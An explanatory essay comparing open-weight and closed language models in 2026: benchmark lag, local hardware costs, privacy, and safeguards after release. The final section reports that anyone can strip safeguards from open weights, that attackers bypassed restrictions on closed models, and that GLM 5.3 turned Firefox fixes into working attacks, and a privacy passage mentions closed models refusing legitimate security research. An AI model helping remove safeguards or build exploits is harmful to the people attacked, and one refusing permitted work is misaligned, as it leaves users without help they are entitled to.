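On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by then, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The table doesn't show a steady trend, since Llama 3.1 was closer to the closed models in July 2024 than R1 was six months later. Ergo, the best American open model, is about three months behind Kimi. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

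*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that using one set of tests for every year is a mistake, because a test is of little use once most models do well on it. The analysis splits the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each. It scales the scores so that the era's best result is 100, averages them, and then measures how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

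In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not catch up until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, open models caught up in 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The SemiAnalysis team concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era.

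Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one depends on which model is taken as the start of the era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the team's tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than by half. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the newest one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in this era.

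The two methods give different results for R1. The date 130 days before its release is September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, so R1 had matched that model on Raschka's index. On the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with R1-0528 in May 2025. The choice of tests can double the measured lag, so a figure in days is less precise than it sounds.

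Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, but this may not explain the whole difference, because the private tests may also happen to cover skills at which open models are weaker. Cloutier and colleagues have a similar worry about their own tests, on which Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5, because they still prefer Fable for daily work.

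Most other estimates for 2026 put open models about four months behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of about four months since January on its own index. That amounts to eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. Mozilla's lag implies that closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, so an open model would manage about seven hours. Mozilla, which promotes open software, says either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. This is generous, since a model fails half the time on tasks at its limit.

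Open models therefore seem to lag by about three to five months on public tests, and probably longer on unfamiliar work. That is a small disadvantage for many uses, but it matters more to someone who needs the best available model for a difficult job.

### Models that fit on a desk

These figures are for the largest open models, which few people can run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes and need a server with eight data-centre graphics processors that costs tens of millions of yen, so the argument for running models locally has to be based on smaller models.

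DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is among the strongest of these. It scores 52 on another Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Opus 5 scores 63, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Claude Opus 5*. Its 284 billion parameters take about 142 GB at 4 bits each. That is too much for one DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop machine with 128 GB of memory, but two can hold it.

Owners of a single machine can compress the model further, to about 2 bits per parameter, but it loses a good deal of quality. ivanusto (2026), in *Day 29｜成本與治理* ("Day 29: Cost and governance"), found that such a version's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 13.6% higher in traditional Chinese and 37.6% higher in English. Ivanov (2026), in *Does the code compile?*, gave models six programming tasks five times each on one desktop machine and checked the results with a compiler and hidden tests.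 The compressed DeepSeek model passed 25 of 30 attempts. Qwen 3.8 27B, with less than a tenth as many parameters but about 4 bits for each, passed 28 and was usually twice as fast. The three-attempt difference could be luck, but the result gives the owner of one machine little reason to choose the larger model.

Llama has mostly dropped out of this competition. Meta went more than a year without releasing an open model before it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, on August 10, 2026. Customers can use its main Muse Spark models only through Meta's own service. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data from Muse Spark and used 4-bit quantization to cut its memory needs from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, so that it runs on a single consumer graphics card.

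By Meta's own account, Muse Glimmer beat similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba on half of about two dozen benchmarks, which makes it competitive but not clearly better. Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the model accepts inputs of 131,000 tokens, half as many as those two rivals. The licence is a bigger change. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomes the switch to Apache 2.0 from the Llama licences, which he calls "janky". Unlike the Llama 2 licence, Apache 2.0 does not restrict training other models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised another open model soon, but Meta's main models remain closed.

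### What a local model costs

The research department of a Japanese internet company tested the cost argument on its own work. GMO Internet Group's (GMOインターネットグループ) *DGX Spark 2 台で DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 を動かす* (2026) ("Running DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on two DGX Sparks") compares that model with Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic. The department had a budget of one to three million yen and considered these options:

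| Hardware | Memory | Price in yen | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | 2.16–2.40 million | 273 GB/s |
| Mac Studio | 256 GB | 1.67 million | 1,200 GB/s |
| Two RTX PRO 6000 cards | 192 GB | 5.7–6.3 million | 1,792 GB/s |
| Eight RTX 5090 cards | 256 GB | 6.9–8.7 million | 1,792 GB/s |

The Mac was cheaper and had faster memory, but it can't run CUDA, the Nvidia platform that much AI software needs. Renting graphics processors at seven to nine dollars an hour would have cost more than the two Sparks after 9 to 13 months of eight-hour working days.

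The department put half of the model on each Spark and connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to it. It then gave both models past tasks from a real project through the same tool, changing only the address the tool sent requests to. This is a sensible design because the surrounding software affects how well a model programs. On tasks that people had already designed in detail, each model met 57 of 59 requirements.

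The tie is limited evidence that the two models are equally capable. Both scored close to full marks, so the tasks may have been too easy to separate them, and with 59 requirements, chance could hide a difference of about six percentage points. Detailed design also leaves the model with fewer difficult decisions. Still, outside testers found the two models close on harder work. DeepSeek's model scored 53.3 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and 12.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 53.8 and 14.1 for Sonnet 5. For writing code to a clear specification, the local model looks like a reasonable substitute. This fits a prediction in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive, automated work.

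The Sparks are slow because a machine has to read the weights in use from memory to produce a token, and their memory is slow. Speculative decoding helps by drafting several tokens with little computation and having the full model check them together, so the machine reads the weights once for several tokens. With two Sparks, Morishige (2026), in *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units*, measured 76 tokens a second, while ivanusto got 42 for a single request and 95 in total for eight at once. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take about two minutes at Morishige's speed and four at ivanusto's single-request speed. That is tolerable for one answer, but a programming agent may need dozens in a row. GMO lists slow responses among the problems it has not solved.

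GMO calculates that, at full use, the machines would break even with Sonnet 5's service after about a year, which implies that the same work would cost roughly 190,000 yen a month through the service. A team that would otherwise pay Anthropic 50,000 yen a month would need nearly four years to break even. Electricity changes little, since the 323 watts ivanusto measured at full load would cost about 85,000 yen a year at 30 yen per kilowatt-hour.

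Prices can change much faster than that. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% the day before DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731. The same percentage cut to Sonnet 5's price would raise GMO's figure from one year to five. GMO calls its figure a rough guide, because both closed and open models keep improving.

Sonnet 5 is also an expensive model to compare against. Customers can use DeepSeek's model through a paid service without buying hardware. Willison describes a chart in which DeepSeek's model costs about $0.028 per test task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3. If the hosted version cost a tenth as much as Sonnet 5 for GMO's work, the Sparks would need ten years to pay for themselves. voluntas (2026), who bought two compatible machines for a company's staff, says in *ローカル LLM 雑感 (2026-08)* ("Thoughts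 on local LLMs") that the cost advantage is very slim and that anyone who cares about value for money should use a hosted service.

Open weights make AI cheaper, but most of the saving comes from inexpensive hosted services. A business usually needs a reason other than saving money to buy its own machines.

### Privacy and control

The other reason many Japanese companies use open models is to protect confidential data. Yamamoto (2026), in *Ollama×AWSでローカルLLM(Qwen・Gemma)を使い個人情報を外に出さず処理する* ("Processing personal data with local LLMs without letting it out"), describes another GMO project, whose text contained so much personal information that the team could not send it to an outside AI service. The team instead ran open models on rented Amazon servers inside the company's private network. Employees at voluntas's company said they found it reassuring to use a fully closed-off system without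 thinking about fees or usage limits.

Keeping data in-house takes some work, however. vLLM, the program GMO used to run DeepSeek's model, sends usage statistics to an outside server every ten minutes by default, and Claude Code has a similar setting. GMO switched both off and blocked all outgoing traffic except to a few approved destinations. Because the installation recipe was unofficial, GMO also built the software itself instead of using a ready-made package, and had an AI review the source code. voluntas uses the same recipe but tells an AI agent to install any updates it needs. This is much less work, but it would make it easier for an attacker who tampered with the recipe to get in.

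A local model also protects its user from a provider's decisions. GMO mentions talk in July 2026 that Claude Fable might become unavailable outside the United States. It also complains that closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security research, whereas a company running its own model can decide what the model should refuse.

Open weights also help people whom commercial developers ignore. Mozilla mentions East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Scientists benefit less. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its training data, so a researcher who finds a strange behaviour in such a model can't easily trace it to the text that caused it.

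### What happens to safeguards after release

The main safety objection to open models concerns the same freedom that GMO values. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, close an account or correct a fault for every user at once. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards. Both people defending computer systems and people attacking them can then get help that a closed model would refuse.

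In October 2026 Japanese readers argued over whether Chinese models were the problem. Nakamoto (中本有哉), who heads VLC Security Lab, had told a local television station that language models from Chinese companies carry out dangerous instructions as given. He clarified this in an ITmedia article by Murata (村田, 2026), *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない* ("Which country's model it is isn't the essential issue"). He said that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between developers, models and versions, and that users can remove them from any open-weight model, whatever country it comes from. He added that attackers have also misused American models, most of which are closed, by bypassing their restrictions.

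Nakamoto said in the television interview that Chinese models have looser protections against hacking than North American ones. Murata's article gives no measurements to support this, and Nakamoto had not confirmed that anyone used a Chinese model in the recent data leaks in Japan. His broader point is more convincing. If any user can remove the safeguards, how strong they are at release matters mainly for ordinary users and careless criminals, while a determined attacker cares more about what the model can do.

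Open models can already do a lot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, using fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Nakamoto advises companies to install security updates early, use multi-factor authentication and monitor their logs. This is good advice, but companies can't install fixes until they are delivered, so browser makers would also have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.
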